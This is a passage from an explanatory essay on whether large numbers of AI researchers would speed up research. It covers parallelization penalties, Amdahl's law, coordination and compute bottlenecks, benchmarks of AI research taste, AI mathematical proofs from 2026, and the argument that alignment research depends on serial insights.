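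The figure of 0.4 is especially poorly sourced in informal debates about AI. In the discussion of the 2025 essay *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a participant chose it as roughly the harshest penalty they had heard of, and believed it came from some studies of software engineering.

A single value of λ probably can't hold at every scale. If λ = 0.4, one researcher thinking 16 times as fast could match a laboratory of 1,000, which is hard to believe. The same value implies that a laboratory of 1,000 makes progress 2.5 times as fast as a laboratory of 100, which is easier to believe. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests one reason why λ might fall as numbers grow. A growing population of AI researchers could take the most easily divided tasks first, leaving tasks that are harder to share. In that case, a value of λ that fitted today's companies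 would be too high for a million copies of an AI.

### When part of the work must come in order

However small λ is, enough researchers can produce any speed you like, as long as λ is above zero. Computer scientists use a different formula, Amdahl's law, for jobs in which some steps have to wait for others. If a share *s* of the work is serial and N workers divide the rest perfectly, then:

**speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/N)**

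As N grows, the second term in the brackets vanishes, and the speed-up approaches its upper limit of 1/s. If 10% of the work is serial, the job can't go more than ten times as fast, however many workers there are.

| Number of workers | Speed-up at λ = 0.4 | 10% serial | 1% serial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 50 | 4.8 | 8.5 | 34 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 9.9 | 91 |
| 10,000 | 40 | 10 | 99 |
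| 1,000,000 | 251 | 10 | 100 |

For small teams, Amdahl's law predicts a larger speedup than the other formula because it has no penalty for duplicated work or meetings. If 10% of the work is serial, the two formulas agree at about 290 workers, and above that Amdahl's law predicts the smaller speedup. If a company went from 1,000 researchers to 10,000, its research would go 2.5 times as fast according to the other formula, but less than 1% faster according to Amdahl's law.

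A small trial may not show which formula applies. SkyPilot, which makes software for running jobs on many computers, tested an AI agent that repeatedly edited a training program, ran a five-minute experiment and kept the changes that helped. With 16 AI chips, the agent could try six model widths at once. It reached a given result in about 8 hours, compared with 72 hours in a simulation of the same work on one chip.

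A ninefold speed-up from 16 chips fits two models. In one, the speed-up is the number of chips raised to the power λ = 0.79. In the other, 5% of the work has to be done serially. With 1,600 chips, the first model would give a speed-up of about 350 and the second about 19. The test added chips rather than researchers, but a trial with 16 researchers would leave the same ambiguity.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies Amdahl's law to discovery. In this model, a task consists of many decisions, and an AI can handle the routine ones because they resemble what it already knows. The novel ones need insight, and Liang argues that each insight depends on understanding the results of the one before. If 90% of scientific labour is routine and 10% is serial insight, unlimited AI labour would compress a century of progress into about ten years.

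Liang assumed the 10% figure to illustrate a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive that AI could compress a century of biology into five to ten years. The general idea that some work has to be serial has better support. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu et al., 2026) uses complexity theory to define computing problems whose steps depend on one another and can't be done efficiently in parallel, including some mathematical reasoning and physical simulations. This doesn't show how much of research is like that.

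Many people can look for the next insight at the same time, even if insights have to come in order, so Liang's claim that extra searchers can't speed up insight is too strong. Suppose a project needs ten insights in order, each attempt at one takes three weeks, and one attempt in ten succeeds. A lone researcher needs ten attempts per insight on average, or 300 weeks in all. With 100 independent researchers, somebody almost always finds each insight in the first round of attempts, and the project takes about 30 weeks.

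More researchers can't shorten the time any further, so the speed-up stops at ten times. If only one attempt in 100 succeeded, the lone researcher would need 3,000 weeks and the speed-up would stop at 100 times. Adding researchers can therefore help more when insights are harder to find, provided that the attempts are independent and people recognise a success.

Faster thinking can shorten each attempt. Liang points out that an AI thinking 100 times as fast as a person could do a year of serial thinking in a few days, though experiments would take as long as before.

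The same limit applies if AIs do most research tasks and people have to do the rest. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that how much AI speeds up a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow overall progress. In the strictest case, research becomes only ten times as fast even if AI does 90% of the work instantly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reaches a similar result for AI research, where human labour constrains research capacity even with unlimited computing power. More capable AI loosens that constraint by taking over more tasks, but growth still slows if the share that only humans can do shrinks too slowly.

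### Large teams and large fields

Both formulas treat progress as one quantity, but adding more researchers, human or AI, may also change the kind of work that gets done. *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014, using the same disruption index that Li and colleagues used in their search for multiples. Large teams tended to develop recent, popular ideas, while small teams drew on older and less popular work and more often produced something that displaced it. Single-author papers were as likely as five-author papers to be among the 5% most cited, but 72% more likely to be among the 5% most disruptive.

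Differences in topic explained only a small part of the pattern. Most of it remained when Wu and colleagues compared the same person's work in smaller and larger teams, which suggests that small teams attracting different people isn't the main reason either. This still isn't an experiment, and people may join a large team when they already have a well-defined project that needs many people.

The disruption index is also as unreliable here as it was for twin discoveries. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2025) argues that longer reference lists lower the index for reasons unrelated to innovation. In their reanalysis, the negative link between team size and disruption was very small, and it turned positive for teams of eight or more.

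Organising 1,000 agents into 200 teams of five could avoid whatever harm large teams do, but it wouldn't help with a problem that Chu and Evans (2021) describe in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, which depends on the size of the whole field. They analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In years when a field published more papers, citations went disproportionately to papers that were already famous, and the list of the most cited papers changed less. In electrical engineering, the top 0.1% of papers received 1.5% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 5.7% when it published 100,000.

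Chu and Evans suggest that readers with too much to read fall back on well-known papers, so promising new ideas can't get enough attention. But a field's most-cited papers may also stay the same because they are right, or because the field has matured, and fields tend to grow as they mature. Citations also measure attention rather than progress, so a field could be advancing quickly while its members keep citing the same classics.

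If the cause is that readers are overloaded, AI researchers might be less affected, since an AI can read far more papers than a person. But they could also make the overload worse for the humans who have to pick out the important results.

### A company with one week to work

The slow-corporations essay tries to estimate the effect of AI researchers without knowing λ or the serial share. It compares three imaginary AI companies with the same total computing power but very different amounts of labour.

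| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All like today's median | A normal mixture | All like the world's 100 best |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp is an imagined company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of thinking in one calendar year. The essay starts from the intuition that SlowCorp would get very little done in its week, perhaps no more than NormalCorp does in a tenth of a year. If that large a cut in labour makes a company ten times less productive, a similarly large increase should make it about ten times more productive. The essay's best guess is that AutomatedCorp would progress about 20 times as fast as NormalCorp.

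The thought experiment is aimed at people who think that a company with too few staff or too little time would be crippled, but that vastly more of both would barely help. They need to explain why today's companies happen to be at the point where extra labour stops being useful. Aliens who had our computers but thought 50 times as slowly as we do could likewise doubt that working at human speed would help researchers much, and they would be wrong.

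The essay allows for some loss from crowding. SlowCorp has only five times fewer staff than NormalCorp, while AutomatedCorp has fifty times more. These two differences in staff change effective labour by about the same factor if λ is about 0.7 for the first and 0.3 for the second, since 5^0.7 and 50^0.3 are both a little over 3. AutomatedCorp's staff also work 50 times faster, so it has about 160 times NormalCorp's effective labour, before counting quality. A guess that research goes 20 times faster therefore leaves plenty of room for limited computing power to slow it down.

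One commenter replied that SlowCorp would fail because nobody has developed ways of working that suit a company with 625,000 chips per researcher. If AI research had always had few people and abundant chips, researchers would have automated much more of their experimenting, and SlowCorp would be slow but could still make progress. Its failure in today's world therefore exaggerates how much labour matters, and the corresponding gain for AutomatedCorp should be less than tenfold. This is a good objection, though it doesn't establish how much less.

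Another commenter worried that 1,000 research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over. This is plausible, since Anthropic's agents converged on similar ideas when left alone. The essay simply assumes that the AIs' thinking would be varied enough to avoid the problem.

But the objection is less damaging than it sounds. If 1,000 groups each find one insight and only 20 of those insights are different, they accomplish as much as 20 groups that never overlap. The exponent predicts the same result when λ is 0.43. A reply in the discussion makes a similar point with λ = 0.4, at which AutomatedCorp's fifty-fold larger workforce makes research only about five times as fast. Most of AutomatedCorp's advantage comes from thinking 50 times as fast, which duplication doesn't affect.

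Duplication would do more harm to a company whose AIs are numerous but no faster or better than its human staff. If no number of groups could find more than the 20 insights, going from 1,000 groups to 10,000 would add nothing, and the exponent would no longer accurately describe the effect of adding groups.

### Methods for dividing up research

How much 1,000 groups duplicate one another's work depends partly on how they are organised. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that methods for organising research could themselves become the limit on its speed. Trammell, who heads economics at Epoch AI, objects that the standard equation lets technology advance at any speed, given enough researchers. In his example, a robot factory can't double its productivity in ten minutes, no matter how many engineers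 arrive, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. A simulator accurate enough for parallel testing would let more engineers contribute at once, but someone would have to build it first.

Trammell's term *parallelization technology* covers anything that helps people or AIs divide work, coordinate it and combine the results. In his model, useful research effort equals the number of researchers available or the number that current methods can keep usefully busy, whichever is smaller.

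Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 1,000 AI researchers and its methods let it use up to 10,000. Each year the number of researchers grows tenfold, while better methods triple the number it can use. For almost two years, the company gains from every researcher it adds. After that, its useful effort triples each year instead of growing tenfold. Three years from the start, it has a million AI researchers but can use only 270,000.

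This matters most for forecasts of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI researchers improve AI, which supplies more AI researchers, and progress keeps accelerating. In Trammell's model, the explosion happens as usually forecast if methods of organising research improve as fast as the supply of researchers grows. If they improve more slowly, but still faster than technology in general, the explosion happens later. If they improve more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it indefinitely.

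Part of the limit on how much extra workers speed up research comes from experiments whose steps must run in order, which more chips can't shorten. The rest comes from coordination. AI has some large advantages there, since a new copy can start with everything its colleagues know, and copies can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects a big one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. Copies may also improve in other ways, such as by gaining research taste, a term used in the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model. But for now, copies of one model think too much alike. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr.

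Liang's paper includes a simple model of the coordination problem for people who each direct AI agents. The time a project takes is:

**time = cE/n + (β + γτ)n**

Here *n* is the number of people, *E* is the size of the task, and *c* is the human effort needed per unit of work. The second term is the coordination overhead. It grows with *n*, and with τ (tau), the output of each person's agents, because colleagues have to fit all that output together. Adding people reduces the first term and increases the second, so there is a best team size.

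In Liang's example, AI makes each person ten times as productive. The best team size falls from 100 people to 18, and the project takes 55 units of time instead of 100, so a tenfold gain for individuals less than doubles the project's speed. Liang chose the coordination costs, so the example illustrates how the gain could disappear but doesn't estimate how much of it would.

*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) provides a small piece of direct evidence. Four AI agents working in parallel beat a single agent on three of four tasks. Their average best score was 21% higher on a programming-contest problem, but they had no advantage on a task that involved improving the training of a small language model. Their progress also slowed, and their score on the contest problem rose by only 1.2% in the second half of the budget.

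Letting the agents communicate didn't reliably help. At the same cost, communicating agents did 13% better than separate ones on one problem and slightly worse on another. On the problem where communication helped, a team that also periodically discarded its working history did 15% better than the separate agents. These results measure scores rather than speed, so they don't give a value for λ, but they do support Trammell's view that the gain from extra agents depends on how they're organised.

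Trammell admits that the rate at which such methods improve has "barely been studied". He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, and looking for the point where extra agents mostly duplicate each other's work. Fixing the time matters because progress also slows when the easy improvements run out, and a long trial would make the two effects hard to tell apart.

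### Experiments as a separate limit

Even perfectly organised researchers need computers to test their ideas on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 on final training runs and the other 90% on experiments. If a company gets 1,000 times as many AI researchers but no more chips, each researcher can run only a thousandth as many experiments.

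Whether that matters depends on how well careful thought can replace experiments. A good researcher may choose experiments better, or learn as much from a small one as a careless researcher learns from a large one. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma). If labour L and computing power K have equal weight, research effort is:

**F = (½K^r + ½L^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ**

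When σ is above 1, labour can make up for missing computing power without limit. When it is below 1, fixed computing power puts a ceiling on research effort. At σ = 0, extra labour is useless without extra computing power. Starting from K = L = 1, here is what happens if labour rises 1,000-fold and computing power stays the same:

| σ | Rise in research effort | Rise in pace if λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
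| 2.58 | 330 times | 10 times |
| 1 | 32 times | 4 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| 0 | None | None |

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If the two are good substitutes, companies should have bought a lot more computing power per researcher. They did, which led to an estimate of 2.58, the most encouraging value in the table.

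The answer changed completely when Whitfill and Wu assumed that researchers need experiments close to the size of the company's largest models. Those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though computing power got cheaper. Under this assumption, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without more large experiments.

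The data are too poor to decide between the two. Whitfill and Wu had a figure for research computing power at only one company in one year, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments, and they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The 90% figure for OpenAI suggests a very different split, though the two sources may define research differently. A constant error in the split would not affect the estimates, which depend on changes over time, but the split may well have changed.

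People who disagree about σ often disagree about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. In the discussion of the slow-corporations essay, one side pointed out that many ideas work in small models but fail in large ones. They also doubted that anyone could have developed training from human feedback, tool use or reasoning models by experimenting on GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019. The other side replied that some older ideas, including the Transformer, have kept working as models became enormously larger. A company short of computing power could also aim for a smaller final model, so that its experiments are close to full size. One estimate in the discussion was that this would set the company back a bit more than four years of algorithmic progress, which might be worthwhile if research went many times faster.

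Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) suggests that better algorithms could also get around the limit by reducing the computing power each experiment needs. The computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard has halved about every eight months. At that rate, the same chips could run eight times as many experiments of a given standard after two years. Whitfill and Wu's second model implies that this would help a company that kept its target capability fixed, but not one that used all its chips for ever more capable models, because better algorithms improve the experiments and the final training run equally.

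Spending patterns provide a rough check on how much a few more researchers would help. If a company spends efficiently, a 1% increase in any input should raise research effort by 1% times that input's share of the budget. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. By this reasoning, 1% more researchers with the same computing power would add about a third of 1% to research effort. This estimate is a poor guide to a 1,000-fold increase, because the share would change as researchers were added.

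Cunningham, Whitfill, Wu and their colleagues call the 2025 estimates of σ inconclusive. In a July 2026 note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill wrote that they found no overwhelming evidence of a bottleneck in experiments, data or computing power, and couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The best test would be for AI companies to randomly assign their teams different amounts of labour and computing power. This would be expensive, though less so with AI labour in place of people. The cheapest option, suggested by Cunningham and colleagues, is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

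## Can numbers make up for weaker judgement, and can AI supply the insight itself?

A company that can't afford more experiments can still choose better ones. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), in *AI Futures Model*, forecast how AI will speed up its own development by tracking two skills, coding and research taste. The model multiplies the amount of experimenting by the taste behind it:

**research effort = research taste × experiment throughput**

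Throughput depends on computing power and coding labour. Taste is the value a company gets from each experiment. The median human researcher has a taste of 1 by definition, and the model's assumed value at the 99.9th percentile is 3.7. That percentile is 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so each standard deviation multiplies the value of an experiment by about 1.5.

Computing power has diminishing returns in the model. If a company has enough coders to keep up, ten times as many chips give only about 4.5 times the throughput (10^0.65). Median researchers would therefore need about 7.5 times as many chips (3.7^(1/0.65)) to match researchers at the 99.9th percentile. On the same assumptions, these companies would all make equally fast progress:

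| Researchers' judgement | Taste | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations below the median | 0.28 | 7,000 |
| 1 standard deviation below | 0.66 | 1,900 |
| Median | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1 standard deviation above | 1.5 | 520 |
| 99.9th percentile | 3.7 | 130 |

In the model, AI researchers with somewhat poor judgement would need only about twice as many chips as median humans. But the formula treats taste only as a multiplier on the value of experiments, so some number of chips will always be enough. The model leaves out experiments that a researcher with poor taste would never think of. It also cannot represent the pattern in the Q-model, where making up for lower ability takes more extra attempts when hits are rarer.

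Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that only some of the model's numbers come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. A survey with just 12 responses gives some support to the assumption that each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor. Nobody can survey researchers nine standard deviations above the median, who would have about 45 times the median researcher's taste if the pattern held that far. The model also averages the taste of everyone at a company, which probably undervalues the few people who set directions for the rest.

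Taste matters most in the later part of the forecast, when AI does all the coding and the supply of chips limits the number of experiments. As an invented example, suppose each doubling of AI software efficiency makes the next doubling take twice as much research effort. If the improved AI has 1.5 times the taste, the next doubling will take a third longer than the last. If it has 2.5 times the taste, the next doubling will take 20% less time, and progress will keep accelerating without more chips or better coding. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this a *taste-only singularity*.

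Their timelines have since shortened. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid 2028.

### Converting ability into copies

Some forecasters treat a gain in ability as an increase in the number of workers. Suppose a company would make progress 1.5 times as fast if either its researchers were all one standard deviation better or it had three times as many of them. These forecasters would then count the gain in ability as a tripling of the workforce. The numbers in this example imply a parallelization exponent of about 0.37, since 3^0.37 is about 1.5.

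Critics reply that no number of average researchers could do what a far better one does. One critic imagines a person who has memorised and understood the entire internet. This person would be very different from any group of ordinary researchers, and might easily find ideas that were almost impossible for everyone else to find. The rate at which ordinary researchers run out of good ideas would then be a poor guide to how many this person could still find.

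A forecaster who uses the conversion answered that it is meant for small changes. It estimates how many average people would make progress as fast as someone slightly above average. The forecast then assumes that each further standard deviation of ability speeds up research by the same factor. If that factor is 1.5, a tenfold speed-up takes about 5.7 standard deviations, which the forecast expresses as roughly 500 times as many researchers. The forecaster agrees that 500 times as many average people might never achieve this speed-up. The number of researchers is only a unit of measurement, and the forecast can still be right if each standard deviation keeps giving the same speed-up.

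This is a reasonable defence of forecasts about AI that gets smarter, but it doesn't help a company that gains more AIs but not smarter ones. A company with 500 times as many middling researchers literally has that many more workers, and the conversion gives no reason to expect a genius's results from them.

How much each improvement in ability speeds up research is uncertain too. The forecaster implicitly assumed that ten times the effective training computation would improve AI researchers enough to speed up research fourfold. A calculation based partly on a survey of researchers at AI companies gave a speedup of only about 2.2 times.

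### Measuring taste in computing power

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured taste as a saving in computing power, close to its role in the AI Futures Model. AI models and human experts attempted the same eight research tasks, including selecting training data and training small language models. The model or expert designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI did all the programming. Each attempt could use one AI chip for up to 40 hours. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score and the model needed 20, the model had twice the expert's taste.

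Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did best, with 2.3 times the taste of the experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The comparison was demanding because it used the best of at least two expert attempts on each task. The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, so about 32 AI attempts cost as much as one human attempt.

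Since December 2025 the leading models' taste on this measure has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. Most of the recent gain has therefore been in reaching good results sooner.

Jaffe and Sherburn put the three-month trend into the AI Futures Model. The probability of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that taste improves as quickly in large-scale AI development as on small tasks with fast, reliable scoring.

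When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks and gave two models no scores while they worked, the models' taste fell to 49% and 40% of its usual value. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance. The test also gave everyone a problem to solve, so it didn't measure whether models can pick problems worth solving.

Weaker models gained less from persisting. After 30 hours of chip time, only 21% of GPT-5's runs went on to improve their solution, compared with 43% for the newer Fable 5.1. OpenAI's older model o1 mostly kept adjusting the settings of its first working solution. The experts needed an estimated 7% of o1's computing budget to match its final result. Even with 14 times the budget, o1 might not match the experts, because a model that only adjusts settings will eventually run out of useful adjustments.

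More thinking may be a better use of persistence than more experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn made one model, Opus 5.0, think longer between experiments. It used chips about 1.4 times as efficiently, at 53% higher total cost, though the uncertainty range includes the possibility of no improvement. It also began to write down numerical predictions before experiments and to set conditions in advance for stopping one early.

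Good predictions save computing power because researchers can skip experiments whose results are already clear. In a separate test on 1,173 experiments, the best models closed about half the gap between a simple guess (that the next score would equal the last) and the best accuracy that random noise allows. The strongest human experts still handled noise better. They measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

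### Choosing among an AI's own ideas

An AI can benefit from choosing more carefully among its ideas, even if the ideas don't improve. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) had a research agent write 15 candidate programs at each step and then pick one to run. The same language model wrote the candidates and chose among them. On 20 machine-learning tasks, the agent got as far in about 15 hours by choosing carefully as it did in 24 hours by choosing at random.

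The scores after 24 hours allow a direct comparison between judgement and brute force. A score of 1 would equal the best published results.

| How the agent chose among the 15 candidates | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| By reading and comparing them | 0.711 |
| By also running small pilot experiments | 0.729 |
| By running all 15 and keeping the best | 0.748 |

The last row is a hypothetical upper bound, because Foster and colleagues counted only the time of the winning candidate. In reality the agent would need roughly 15 times as many full experiments. Reading and comparing the candidates achieved about 40% of the gain from running them all, and adding pilot experiments raised this to about 70%.

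Even when it ran every candidate, the agent fell well short of the best published results. This bound assumes that the agent always takes the best immediate option, so an agent that sometimes pursued a candidate with weak early results might do better. But an agent that already picks well among its own candidates needs better candidates, which more careful selection can't provide.

Agents are less impressive when they choose their own questions. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models seven new papers on language technology and asked them to propose small follow-up experiments in batches of five and rank those in each batch. Other AIs then attempted all 415 experiments, and three AI auditors judged the results. The agents' first choice was the auditors' favourite in 38% of the batches, compared with 20% for a random pick. But picking the experiment the agent wrote down first did about as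 well, so there is little evidence that the ranking was useful.

The auditors and two AI judges of novelty considered 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. On one paper, four leading models from two companies, each working both alone and as a team, all wrote down the same experiment first. Using several models may add less variety than expected. Teams also cost about 56% more than single agents, and Kanke found no clear overall improvement in their proposals.

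### Predicting which research will matter

Testing whether a model can recognise important research is harder, because someone has to decide what counts as important. An early test used citations as the measure. Models read summaries of 38 papers from early 2024 on training language models with reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. They compared the papers in pairs, predicting which would gain citations faster, and the researchers turned these choices into a ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 did about equally badly.

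When Gemini could read each paper's full introduction and methods, its score rose to 0.525, where 1 would be a perfect correlation with the real ranking. Those sections often discuss how the work turned out, so this was no longer a real forecast. No humans took the test, and people might have done badly too.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton compared how well models and experts judge research proposals. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by an AI. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had clearly preferred one proposal. Other researchers agreed with that preference about 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and no other model did clearly better than chance.

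The experts' 77% comes partly from keeping only the clearest cases. Before they discussed the proposals in pairs, and without any filter for confidence, the experts agreed only 53% of the time. A model could therefore fail this test partly because its taste differs from that of a small group of experts who often disagree with each other.

Developers may be able to train taste directly where results provide a clear answer. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a dataset for training small models to predict which of two competing ideas will do better. It contains 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, each with a known winner. This teaches a model to recognise what raises a benchmark score, which may be a different skill from recognising which benchmark is worth building.

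The largest test bearing directly on whether numbers can make up for judgement is *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Six models searched the literature up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 research proposals in four areas of AI. Zhong and colleagues then checked how often the proposals matched papers that people published in 2026. On average, the proposals reached about 18% of the human level, defined as the overlap of human papers with one another.

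Writing more proposals helped little. For two of the models, Zhong and colleagues increased the number from 300 to the number of human papers, which was up to 17 times more. The overlap rose slowly and plateaued far below the human level, as one would expect if the copies shared a blind spot.

The models fell proportionally further behind on approaches than on problems. Among human papers on machine-learning systems, 28% shared a problem with another human paper and 4% shared an approach. Even with assigned topics, DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched 1.8% of the papers on their problem and 0.1% on their approach.

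Matching human papers is an imperfect measure of taste because it doesn't count brilliant ideas that nobody else had. Authors in 2026 could also read one another's latest work, which was unavailable to the AIs. Of the six models, Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas, but expert reviewers rated its proposals lowest.

Those reviewers provide better evidence about quality. They read a sample of AI proposals and human papers without knowing which was which, and rated how likely each was to succeed. On a scale of 0 to 100, the human papers averaged 71 and the AI proposals 50. AI proposals that resembled no human paper averaged 47, so they don't seem to include many good ideas that people had overlooked. Part of the gap may be because people publish the projects that worked, while nobody had yet tried the AI proposals. Most of the six models were small or old, so the study is more informative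 about mid-capability AI researchers than about the best ones.

### Insight in mathematics

The best AI systems can now supply decisive ideas, at least in mathematics and theoretical computer science. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving any problem whose solutions are easy to check. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years and knew the existing methods very well, as saying that the proof invents a completely new construction, which fits the definition of an insight.

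Later that month OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set so that they satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves at most three variables. Checking every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis was that the number of steps must grow exponentially with *n* for any method, but the AI found a method for which it grows more slowly.

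Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of its own refutation on 16 October, with no human input. OpenAI released its work ten days later. This resembles the independent discoveries that Merton collected, and suggests the idea didn't depend on one model's lucky guess. However, competitors can also learn where to look from rumours that a problem has a solution.

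On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. The determinant is a sum in which some terms have minus signs, and the permanent is the same sum with every sign positive. There are shortcuts for calculating the determinant of a large table, but the AIs proved that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent if one uses only additions and multiplications.

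Companies could give a misleading impression by announcing only their successes, so it helps to start from a fixed list of problems. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder, a writer on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

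The same analysis tested whether AI mainly succeeds by finding counterexamples. A counterexample can be found by trying huge numbers of cases, while a proof has to cover every case, so a large share of counterexamples would suggest that AI relied on brute persistence. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This is useful evidence against the brute-force explanation, but it is rough because some counterexamples take great ingenuity and some proofs come from a long search.

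The number of failed attempts behind each proof also matters. The model found the core of the 3-SAT algorithm with "no human input", but that description leaves out how many approaches it tried first. If it succeeded once in 10,000 attempts, it still had an insight, but its success depended heavily on persistence. Such a low success rate is workable in mathematics because the proof-checking language Lean can reject errors automatically. A field that depends on people to judge each attempt would need far more of their time.

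People had also done part of the work by stating the conjectures, which gave the AI precise targets that experts already considered important. These successes are therefore much stronger evidence that AI can solve problems than that it can choose them.

The models that proved these results were among the most capable in the world, and at least some were unreleased. The results don't imply that many mid-capability models would have found the same ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn looked for invention in 540 solutions from 18 released models and found no component that was new to the literature. They also found none in about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. The human experts' solutions contained no inventions either, so the tasks may not have required any.

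Some mathematicians think solved problems are the wrong measure. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), 25 Fields Medalists, including Terence Tao, accepted that AI can solve major problems but argued that solving them is only a proxy for understanding. A proof that nobody understands settles one question without helping anyone choose the next. But understanding can follow quickly. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days of OpenAI's release.

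## Which parts of alignment research depend on insights that must come in order?

The mathematical proofs of 2026 settled questions that people had already stated precisely. In much of alignment research, nobody has found the precise question yet. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long worked on alignment theory, thinks finding it will take several new ideas in sequence. He doubts that a bigger workforce would find them much sooner.

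He illustrates this with an imaginary project that needs 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 split into five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. More realistically, he says, it might take 1,800 people ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. The other 100 person-years consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, no matter how many people help. These four can run in parallel, so the whole project needs at least 25 years. If human-level AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Bringing it two years closer would leave too little time to finish, even if doing so got all 900 person-years of divisible work done.

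Soares was answering researchers who make AI more capable and defend this by saying that their work helps alignment even more. His rule of thumb is that work close to observing how present systems behave is parallel, because many people can make different observations at once, while work that needs the right concepts for thinking about minds is serial. He compares this serial work to Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, which he thinks required someone to go away and rethink the basics for years.

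He also thinks that fields such as mathematical analysis and quantum physics often developed around slightly wrong concepts. A new generation learned those concepts well enough to see what was wrong, and was still young enough to find a different approach. If alignment needs three rounds of this, even a huge field would struggle to complete them in five years.

His argument has three premises:

1. Aligning AI that is much smarter than people requires concepts that nobody has yet.
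2. People find such concepts one after another, and each takes years that extra researchers can't do much to shorten.
3. By the time there is advanced AI to study, only a few years will remain.

The conclusion is that researchers who join at that point will run out of time, however much parallel work they do.

People who are hopeful about automation often accept the third premise. According to *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), some researchers and forecasters expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. The paper itself argues that the main obstacle is a lack of institutional capacity, which smarter AI wouldn't automatically provide.

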